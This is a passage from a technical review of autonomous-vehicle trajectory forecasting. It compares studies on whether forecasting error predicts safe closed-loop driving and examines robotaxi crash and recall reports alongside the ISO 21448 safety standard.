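*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests a branching planner on 1,118 simulated nuPlan scenarios in which other vehicles react to the ego vehicle. The planner generates futures for the ego vehicle and the other agents together. All branches share the first four seconds, and the planner averages each path's score over three possible continuations. Higher is better in every column.

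| How the planner scores a path | Overall | Collisions | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score over 4 s | 92.95 | 98.21 | 93.38 | 92.67 | 99.64 |
| Single score over 8 s | 91.97 | 98.73 | 95.20 | 89.04 | 98.37 |
| Several futures over 8 s | 93.13 | 98.26 | 94.81 | 94.28 | 99.19 |

Looking further ahead with a single score improved safety but made the car brake earlier and more jerkily. Averaging over several futures restored comfort and kept much of the gain in time to collision, but almost none of the gain in avoiding collisions. Overall, averaging beat the four-second score by only 0.18 points. CoPlanner gives every continuation equal weight, so a better-calibrated forecaster wouldn't change its choice.

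### Forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's action

A car can also freeze because its forecasts ignore the effect of its own movements. Suppose the ego vehicle needs to merge into a line of slow traffic. The forecaster predicts that each driver will keep the gap closed, so the planner waits. Some of those drivers would make room if the ego vehicle indicated and moved towards the lane line.

To account for how other drivers react to the ego vehicle, the planner needs a separate forecast for each of its possible actions. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a non-reactive tree and a reactive one. In the first, the other driver continues much as before, with some random variation, while in the second, a model of driver behaviour predicts the response to the ego vehicle's movements.

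Reactive trees are harder to compute because a planner can't remove unlikely branches in advance. As *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (2022) explains, the probability of each branch depends on the path the planner has yet to choose. One remedy is to branch only in the first few steps. With three possible reactions per step, branching for eight steps gives 3⁸ = 6,561 futures, while branching for two gives nine. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) uses this method, with each branch representing a joint reaction of several nearby drivers.

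Reactive forecasts reduce freezing but can make a car drive too aggressively. If the model predicts that 99% of drivers will make room when only 90% do, the planner may pull into a gap that is closing. Training on recorded driving can cause this error. Human drivers often start to merge after someone has already made room, so a model may learn that merging causes others to yield when the yielding came first. Keeping a branch in the plan for the case where the other driver doesn't yield gives some protection.

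### How many warnings are too many?

Even an accurate detector of unfamiliar scenes gives mostly false warnings if such scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but also goes off in 5% of ordinary scenes. In 100,000 scenes:

| | Scenes | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 warnings, about 2%, are correct. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the car gets about 18 warnings an hour and a correct one about every three hours. A human driver would probably learn to ignore them. For half the warnings to be correct, the detector could give a false warning in only about one of every 1,000 ordinary scenes.

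Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their false alarms were independent. Both would go off in about 90% of unfamiliar scenes and 0.25% of ordinary ones, so about 27% of the warnings would be right. Two detectors that rely on the same forecaster will often be wrong about the same scenes, so the real gain is smaller.

The usefulness of a warning that is right 2% of the time depends on the response. With the costs from the start of this section, braking costs 5 each time, so braking at every warning is worthwhile only if an unfamiliar scene would otherwise lead to a collision more than 5 / (0.0187 × 1,000) = 27% of the time. Easing off the accelerator might cost only 0.5, and if that were enough to prevent the collision, the threshold would fall to 2.7%. A planner can act on frequent, unreliable warnings by slowing slightly, but an emergency stop requires much stronger evidence.

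## Does a lower forecasting error make the car drive more safely?

Better forecasts of where other agents will go should help a planner avoid them. Researchers can test this by connecting several forecasters to the same planner, letting each combination drive in a simulator, and checking whether the forecasters with the lowest errors on recordings also produce the best driving. Most such tests have found a weak link or none, though several are too small or too indirect to be conclusive.

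### Eight forecasters and two planners

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran an early test of this kind. Their eight forecasters ranged from constant velocity to the neural networks HiVT and LaneGCN. Each forecaster guided the ego vehicle through 50 simulated scenarios, along 50-metre routes shared with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness. One of the planners rarely caused collisions, so the researchers measured safety by how often another agent came within 1 metre of the ego vehicle.

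They used two planners. The simpler one, RVO, treats each forecast as certain. The other, DESPOT, allows for uncertainty and for other agents' reactions.

The researchers list how much each change in the error measure brought the correlation closer to −1, which would be a perfect match between lower error and better driving. Those changes imply roughly these correlations:

| Error measure | With RVO | With DESPOT |
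|---|---|---|
| ADE on fixed recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| minADE on fixed recordings | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE during the drive itself | −0.77 | −0.51 |

With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better when it used forecasters with larger errors on recordings. Tran and colleagues reject the idea that this effect is real. With only eight forecasters, the correlation of 0.65 could easily be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.93.

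The errors made during the drive matched the driving score much better. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call the dynamics gap, meaning that recordings leave out the feedback loop described in the first section. In that loop, a forecast changes how the ego vehicle drives, which changes what other agents do.

By their calculation, the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. But with RVO, switching from ADE to minADE removed 70% of the mismatch without any closed-loop driving, so the two explanations must overlap and their percentages can't be treated as shares of a single total. Bad driving may also cause forecasting errors by creating traffic that is hard to forecast. And a developer who has measured the errors during a drive can instead score the drive directly.

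Computing time also affected the results. The next table shows DESPOT's scores when the simulator gives it the time it would have on the road, ten times as long, and thirty times as long. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
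| LSTM, a recurrent network | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

When the DESPOT planner ran in real time, the car drove best with constant-velocity forecasts. Their lead over HiVT shrank from 0.137 to 0.008 when the planner had thirty times as long. DESPOT needs many forecasts for each decision, so it plans poorly when the forecaster is slow. The RVO planner needs only one forecast per step, and its results did not depend on the time limit.

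*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) later combined newer forecasters with several planners and also found that higher accuracy did not always bring better driving. In some cases, versions with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well as the full models or better. The two studies disagree about whether consistency between successive forecasts matters. Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between consistency and driving, while Bouzidi and colleagues count it among the critical factors. The planners may explain the difference, since inconsistent forecasts would cause more trouble for a planner that keeps revising its path in response to new ones.

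### Nine thousand scenes and a misleading correlation

A much larger study seems to show that more accurate forecasts go with worse driving. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested three learned forecasters, all trained on Waymo data, in 9,059 nuScenes scenes. The planner, which builds its candidate paths relative to the lane, received six trajectories per agent. The driving score again combined safety, comfort and efficiency.

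For each forecaster, the researchers calculated the correlation between its score in a scene and the quality of the driving in that scene. They reversed the sign of the errors, so a useful measure should correlate positively with driving quality.

| Measure | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| minADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.39 |
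| minFDE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Diversity of the forecasts | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Proposed combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Scenes with lower errors tended to have worse overall driving, with correlations from −0.34 to −0.42 across all the error measures in the study. Lower errors also went with very slightly more collisions, but these correlations were close to zero, between 0.00 and 0.12.

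But these correlations compare scenes, and a developer needs to compare forecasters. In a traffic jam, other cars barely move, so any forecaster will have small errors, while the ego vehicle makes slow and jerky progress. On an open road, other cars travel further and the errors grow, but the driving is easy. Suppose two forecasters have these results:

| Scene | Error of A | Driving score with A | Error of B | Driving score with B |
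|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | 0.5 m | 60 | 1.0 m | 55 |
| Open road | 2.0 m | 90 | 3.0 m | 85 |

With each forecaster, the car drives better in the scene where the error is larger. But in both scenes, the car drives better with A, which also has the lower error, so a developer would be right to choose the more accurate forecaster. The negative correlations that Da and colleagues found are compatible with this situation, and they don't show which of the three forecasters led to the best driving.

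The same objection applies to the score they propose:

score = P × diversity + (1 − P) × (−ADE),

where P is the probability, according to a separate network, that the scene is critical. Diversity measures the area over which the forecasts spread. The idea is that a planner needs a wide range of futures at a busy junction and an accurate forecast on a quiet road. However, P depends on the scene, so the score can follow the type of scene even if the forecasts have no effect on the driving. Its correlations are also weak, since 0.18 to 0.27 corresponds to 3% to 7% of the variation in driving quality. Diversity on its own had a strong correlation, but the sign was positive for AutoBot and negative for the other two, which makes it hard to recommend as a general measure.

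Neither Tran and colleagues nor Da and colleagues tested the miss rate. The closest evidence comes from *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which measures how open-loop ADE, FDE and miss rate with a 2-metre limit improve as the training set grows to 8,192 hours of driving. All three improved at similar rates, with an exponent of about −0.4. At that rate, ten times as much data would remove about 60% of the part of each score that more data can improve. So when a developer improves one model with more data, its miss rate will probably fall along with its average error. This does not carry over to comparisons between designs, because some forecasters in earlier sections had the same minFDE but different miss rates.

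### Evidence from planned ego paths

The studies below measure how far the ego vehicle's own planned path is from the path one human driver chose. That error can't directly show whether forecasts of other agents help. But there are far more results for planned paths, and they raise the same question of whether a closer match to a recording means safer driving.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked people to look for danger directly. Their method, FluidTest, shows annotators a planned path next to the path of an expert driver. The annotators decide whether the plan adds a threat that the expert's path does not have, such as failing to yield to a cyclist. Software then sorts the threats into 32 types, based on California's handbook for drivers, and people review the cases it can't resolve. These are the results for three planners in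 151 difficult scenes from Waymo's data:

| Planner | Average error over 5 s | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Ranking the planners by error gives the reverse of ranking them by threats. With 151 scenes, the gap between 65% and 51% is probably not due to chance, but the gap between 53% and 51% could be. The errors differ by only 18 centimetres, so the result mainly shows that differences this small are a poor indicator of safety. A planner with an error of 10 metres might well have been the most dangerous.

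The labels also require judgment. Three researchers from the project agreed fully on 79% of scenes, but the two other annotators were less consistent. A "threat" includes possible future risks, so a rate of 65% does not mean Poutine would crash in 65% of these scenes.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares two whole benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, using published results for end-to-end models. NAVSIM plays out a four-second plan while the other agents follow their recorded paths. In Bench2Drive, the model drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, and other agents react to it.

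The study first compared the ordinary displacement error of seven models with their closed-loop driving scores. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the ranks in its table give −0.14. Both values are negative, as expected if a lower error means a better score. With only seven models, though, chance is a plausible explanation for any rank correlation weaker than about 0.79 in either direction, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate link.

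NAVSIM's own score did much better. It combines checks for collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Of 15 models, eight had complete results on both benchmarks:

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

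So a test that checks for specific failures predicted closed-loop results much better than distance from a human path did. But the collision-avoidance score was the weakest predictor in the table, partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. SafeDrive had the best collision-avoidance score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules used for these eight results.

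The driving score reflects speed as well as safety. Under the stricter rules used for the seven-model comparison, each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60, and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.70. A car that finishes its route after hitting one other car scores 60, while one that finishes safely with two penalties for slowness scores 0.7² × 100 = 49.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) examined drives by VaVAM, an end-to-end model, in HUGSIM, a simulator that recreates real streets. The model's plans were closer to the human path in episodes that ended in a collision, with a median distance of 1.2 metres, than in episodes that the car completed, where the median was 2.0 metres. This comparison has the same weakness as the correlations across scenes. A collision may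 also end an episode early, before the car has had time to drift far from the human path.

The main experiment is more convincing because it changes one thing at a time. It keeps the start and endpoint of each plan fixed and smooths the points in between, so that the car can follow the path without impossible jerks or turns. The table compares the errors of the same plans before and after smoothing.

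| Model | Change in average error | Change in endpoint error | Driving score before | Driving score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | −0.03 m | 0 m | 23.1 | 39.6 |
| UniAD | +0.03 m | 0 m | 27.8 | 37.3 |

After smoothing, UniAD's plans were slightly further from the human path, but its driving score rose by 9.5 points. A miss rate based on the endpoint would be the same before and after smoothing. The problem was in the middle of the plans. For VaVAM, the share of planned positions that overlapped another agent rose from 1.2% at the first point to 8.2% at 2.5 seconds, then fell to 3.5% at the end. Part of the improvement in the driving score may come from comfort, which the score includes along with collisions and route completion.

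Training can also make a car safer in ways that barely show when evaluators score only single plans. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compares models trained only on recordings with models that also practised recovering from their own mistakes in simulation. Both kinds performed about equally well when the car followed a whole six-second path without replanning. When the car replanned as often as possible, the models that had practised recovering had 22% fewer collisions on nuScenes and 17% fewer on Argoverse 2.

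### Where lower error and better driving go together

The evidence for open-loop scores is stronger when researchers study a single model. Sun and colleagues sorted each planner's paths into ten groups by displacement error and counted the threats in each group. Larger errors went with more threats within one planner's outputs, but the relationship was weaker when they compared different planners.

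The average error over five seconds and the endpoint error correlated better with the threats than the average error over three seconds did. Sun and colleagues explain that many failures become visible only once the path has, for example, entered a junction or ended in the wrong lane. This gives some support to endpoint measures, including the miss rate. However, part of the correlation comes from how a threat is defined, because a plan identical to the expert's path has zero error and can't add a threat.

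The strongest evidence in favour of open-loop scores comes from Waymo's 2025 scaling study. Baniodeh and colleagues started with forecasters of the same design that differed in size and in the amount of computation used for training. They then briefly trained each one to plan the ego vehicle's path along a given route. In the closed-loop test, the procedure was:

1. The model generates 128 possible paths for the ego vehicle.
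2. A program chooses a path that is close to the others on average, with a bonus for progress.
3. The simulated car follows that path for 0.1 seconds, and the model generates new paths.
4. After 30 seconds, the evaluator checks whether the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver.

Any of the three outcomes in step 4 counted as a failure. The researchers adjusted the bonus for each model so that they all drove about equally assertively. Otherwise, a larger model might have looked safer only because it drove more cautiously.

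As training computation increased, minADE and the number of closed-loop failures fell along similar curves. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop driving. They suggest earlier studies found no such link because the models being compared differed in design, size and training objective all at once.

Two of the three kinds of failure the researchers count are departures from the human driver's progress, so a model that imitates people better will fail less often almost by definition. The combined failure figure does not show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions. They also warn that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for these measures.

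Other scaling studies disagree on whether closed-loop results follow the same kind of trend as open-loop error. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop losses and closed-loop collision results both improved along power laws as training data grew. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a power law for fitting recorded paths but different patterns for closed-loop measures, and warns that more data does not improve driving indefinitely.

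These studies suggest that a lower error is a reasonable sign of progress when a developer trains a larger version of the same model or adds data. It is much weaker evidence when the models have different designs, and weaker still when the improvement comes from a change aimed at the score. For example, a developer can lower the miss rate just by choosing the K trajectories differently, as an earlier section described, and nothing in the scaling results suggests that this would make the car safer.

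### Limits of closed-loop tests

All these studies judge forecasting errors against closed-loop tests, but those tests can be wrong too. For example, if the other agents follow their recorded paths, a car behind the ego vehicle can drive into it if the ego vehicle is slower than the original driver was.

*AETHER* (2026) measures this effect by running the same scenes with recorded traffic and with traffic that reacts. With recorded traffic, there were 200 vehicle collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault, and 98% of them were rear-end collisions. The ego vehicle had braked hard shortly before only 6% of the 200. Over 656 pairs of runs, reactive traffic reduced such collisions by 0.28 per run. Collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose by 0.04 per run, which could be chance. These results are a reason to count at-fault collisions separately when evaluating with recorded traffic.

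Reactive traffic has the opposite weakness, because simulated drivers can yield too readily. Sun and colleagues describe a planner that accelerates when it should yield and avoids a collision only because the simulated driver gives way. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) uses reactive agents for training but recorded ones for testing. Yadav and Meisen argue that the result of a test with reactive agents would depend partly on how accurately the simulator predicts the other drivers. They also note that a model trained with recorded traffic can learn to wait for a gap that is certain to open.

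Some simulators instead add deliberately aggressive vehicles. Gao, Gao and colleagues replayed recorded human drives in HUGSIM for *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns. The drives scored 0.88 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them, because a replayed driver can't react. A low score in such a test may be due more to the added vehicles than to poor everyday driving.

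The choice of simulator can reverse how two models rank. Gao and colleagues tested the same models on turns in several simulators. WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns in HUGSIM but 9% in AlpaSim, while Alpamayo 1.5 passed 42% in HUGSIM and 66% in AlpaSim. Models usually did best in the simulator their developers used for training or reporting results. Results from one planner also may not hold for another. In the 2023 study, a lower minADE was associated with better driving under the RVO planner but slightly worse driving under DESPOT.

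Scores can also cluster near the top of a benchmark's range. On NAVSIM, a model called DrivoR scores 93.7 and the recorded human drive scores 94.6. But DrivoR passed 13% to 54% of the turns, depending on the simulator, while the human drive passed 88% to 100%. NAVSIM never feeds the consequences of a model's plan back to it, so Wang, Jiang and colleagues call it open-loop, though Sun and colleagues count it among the closed-loop tests. Scores don't cluster near the top on every benchmark. On HUGSIM, the best published score for a model that had not trained on it is less than half the maximum.

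Collisions in simulation are also so rare that comparing forecasters by collision rate requires very large tests. If one forecaster leads to a collision in 1% of drives and another in 2%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 drives with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 drives each, the expected numbers of collisions are 0.5 and 1. Driving scores reduce this problem by including more frequent events, such as close passes, hard braking and slow progress, but a forecaster can then improve the score without preventing any collisions.

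## What do crashes on public roads show about forecasting errors?

Real crashes avoid the weaknesses of simulators, but they are too few and too varied to rank forecasters. They are still useful because some official reports describe what the software forecast before the crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) independently investigates selected crashes. Companies must also file recall reports with the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update. Recall reports are the companies' own accounts, so they deserve more caution than the NTSB's reports.

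### A pedestrian whose track kept disappearing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how Uber's software forecast an object's path. The software combined the object's past track with a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's past track.

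| Time before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | no path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | other | standing still |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the last two forecasts |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
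| 1.5 s | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Until the last line, no forecast showed her crossing in front of the car. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving sideways. Even when her class stayed the same long enough for the software to build a new track, it still predicted that she would follow the lane.

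These errors used up the time available for braking. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact at 2.6 seconds before the crash, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within those limits. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained.

Uber's planning software made the outcome worse. To avoid braking for false alarms, it suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, rather than brake fully to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit the pedestrian.

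The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track after reclassifying it and to allow maximum automatic braking when a crash was unavoidable.

A miss rate could have revealed the forecasting fault, but only if the test reproduced the lost track and included people crossing away from crosswalks. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 4.2 metres in three seconds, so a forecast of standing still would count as a miss under a 2-metre limit. A public benchmark normally supplies one continuous track with a fixed class, so it would not have reproduced the lost track. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not consider people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's fleet had already driven this route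 about 50,000 times, so repeated driving was no substitute for such a test.

### Reacting to a future that did not happen

A forecaster can also contribute to a crash by predicting a danger that never appears. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane for right turns and buses. The speed limit was 25 mph.

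According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard in the middle of its turn. The other car then left its lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Gizmodo reported two injuries, which the recall report does not mention.

Cruise barred its fleet from making such left turns and reduced the area where the cars drove. On 6 July it released software with better forecasts. It says this software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. The company describes the car's original stop as a choice between two risks, and the police report put most of the blame on the speeding driver. The forecast was reasonable, because most cars in a right-turn lane turn right. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an earlier version of the filing,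 adds that NHTSA suggested informing the public through a recall notice.

A car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made a similar error in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a fault that occurs when another car creeps out of a driveway and then stops. Above 40 mph, the Zoox car could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the Zoox car's lane, plan its path around that prediction, and be unable to correct the plan in time. In Las Vegas, the unoccupied robotaxi collided with a passenger car, but nobody was hurt.

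Zoox paused its driverless fleet. In simulations, the problem appeared only above 40 mph, so the company resumed driving on slower roads two days later. It had updated all its cars by 17 April. Speed probably matters because a fast car needs more room to stop and has less time to act on a corrected forecast.

The miss rate is a poor way to detect either fault because it ignores probabilities. A forecaster could get a hit by including one trajectory in which the car in the driveway stops, even if it gave that trajectory a very low probability. A calibration check on cars emerging from driveways would be more likely to find the problem.

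Cruise does not say whether its forecaster also gave the speeding car some chance of going straight. If it did, the forecast might have counted as a hit, and the weakness would be in how the planner used it. A contingency planner would have searched for a path that was safe whether or not the car went straight, although there may not have been one in the middle of a junction.

### An articulated bus and a backwards pickup

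Other crashes involved vehicles that moved in unusual ways. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and its rear section then hid its front section from the car's sensors. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) says the software assumed that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. But the bus was slowing down, so the car braked too late.

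Cruise calls this a prediction fault, but it also involved tracking, since the software was wrong about where the front of the bus was at that moment. A test on the car's own tracks could trigger the fault, while a benchmark that represents each bus as a single box with a clean track probably never would. If a bus brakes at 2 m/s², a constant-speed forecast is wrong by 4 metres after two seconds, which is a miss under a 2-metre rule.

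Cruise had also introduced the fault recently, in a software release on 12 January, and removed it from all 300 affected vehicles with an update on 25 March. A low miss rate measured in December would therefore have been no evidence about the software on the road in March. Developers have to repeat the test for each release, using scenes in which long vehicles bend and block part of themselves from view.

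In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the middle turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

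Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect forecast of how the pickup would move, caused by the pickup staying at an angle to the truck instead of following directly behind it. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

Waymo does not give the size of the forecasting error. A sideways error of 1.5 metres could be enough to cause such a contact, but it would not count as a miss under a 2-metre rule. The fault might therefore not have raised the miss rate even if the test set had contained a pickup towed in this way, which most test sets probably do not.

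### Incidents that a miss rate does not measure

Many robotaxi incidents are unrelated to forecasting other road users. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter hit a stationary Zoox car in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car started to move but did not touch the person. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of someone lying next to the car at very low speeds. This was a perception fault, and forecasting could not help once the software had lost track of the person.

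A planning error made Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses start moving again while the buses' lights were still flashing or their stop arms were out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says this could happen if the software determined that the car was blocking the bus. Correctly forecasting that the bus would stay still would not have prevented the error.

Waymo's 2026 recalls were larger, mainly because its fleet had grown, and they concerned different problems. In June, the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On 18 May alone, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

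The problem returned between 1 October and 9 November, with 11 closed-lane incidents but no collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and took them off freeways while it worked on a lasting fix. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The other November recall covered intersections where police officers or city workers direct traffic by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, treats this as part of a wider difficulty with the social side of driving.

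All of these incidents could have happened even with a miss rate of zero. A forecaster could predict the exact position of an officer's body, and the planner would still lack the information that the raised hand means "stop". Cones and closure signs don't have future trajectories worth forecasting.

In other cases, nobody has yet established which part of the software failed, if any did. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A forecaster that needs a past track cannot predict the path of a child the sensors have not detected, but a planner can slow the car near parked vehicles outside a school.

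Needless braking is also hard to trace to one module. In April 2024, a Zoox test car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle ran into the back of the car. The cause could have been a forecast that the cyclist would swerve, an error in locating the cyclist, or an overcautious planner. When Cruise corrected unexpected braking in a 2024 recall, its updates changed perception, prediction and planning.

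### What zero misses would prove

The forecasting cases raise the question of how much testing would be needed to rule out such faults. Suppose a forecaster had no misses in 25,000 independent cases, roughly the size of the Argoverse 2 test set. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, an evaluator sets this probability to 5%:

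p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25,000) ≈ 3 / 25,000 = 0.00012.

Even with a perfect result, the true miss rate could therefore be as high as about 1.2 in 10,000 cases. Current forecasters miss more than 10% of cases on Argoverse 2, far above that limit.

Cruise reported one crash of the kind described above in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. A fault that caused a crash in 1.2 of every 10,000 turns would have produced about 15 crashes. An evaluator would need about 370,000 independent cases without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that a failure happens less than once in 123,560 cases.

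The calculation also assumes that the test cases come from the same mix of situations as the driving. If the test set has no pickups towed backwards, adding another million ordinary cases will not show how the forecaster handles one. (Benchmarks of rare cases help, but only with the kinds of rarity that their designers thought of.)

Even a precise miss rate can't be converted directly into crashes per mile. A forecaster that makes ten forecasts a second for each of ten agents makes 360,000 an hour. It would miss about 43 times an hour at a rate of 1.2 misses per 10,000 forecasts, and 46,800 times at a rate of 13%. Cars don't crash that often, so nearly all of these misses must be harmless or soon corrected by a later forecast.

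Errors also occur in runs. If a driver's unexpected turn makes the forecast wrong for two seconds, that one event produces 20 misses. Counting each miss as a separate danger would overstate the risk, but assuming that the misses are independent would understate it badly. With a 13% miss rate, the probability of 20 independent misses in a row would be about 2 in a billion billion. In Tempe, the software failed to predict the woman's path for more than four seconds. In Phoenix, two cars with the same software made the same mistake within minutes of each other.

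A crash rate would need a different calculation:

crashes per mile = dangerous situations per mile × share in which the forecast is wrong for long enough to matter × share of those in which nothing else prevents a crash.

If a car met one dangerous situation every 100 miles, its forecast failed in 1% of them, and braking or another driver's reaction prevented a crash in 99% of those failures, the car would crash once every million miles. A benchmark miss rate is most similar to the 1% forecast failure rate, but it counts single forecasts in scenes that researchers selected for difficulty, whether or not the agent threatens the ego vehicle. It doesn't measure how often dangerous situations occur or how often a crash is prevented after a forecast fails.

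### What safety standards ask for

In Tempe, Uber's system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software worked as designed, and the design was inadequate. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with this kind of hazard. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has not malfunctioned but has an inadequate specification or limited performance. It also covers foreseeable misuse. (A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems.)

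Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, such as a person crossing away from a crosswalk. They estimate the risk, change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and test again. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers aim to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and to find enough of the unknown ones that the remaining risk is acceptable. A miss rate for a specific group, such as pedestrians away from crosswalks, can help them assess known scenarios. It helps much less with finding unknown ones, because it only covers scenarios that someone has already put in the test set.

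*Uncertainty as a criterion for SOTIF evaluation of deep learning models* (2024) proposes epistemic uncertainty as an additional criterion under ISO 21448. It estimates a trajectory forecaster's uncertainty with a single-pass method. In tests on CARLA simulator data, high uncertainty revealed weaknesses in unfamiliar and potentially hazardous scenarios. Developers could then use those scenarios for further training.

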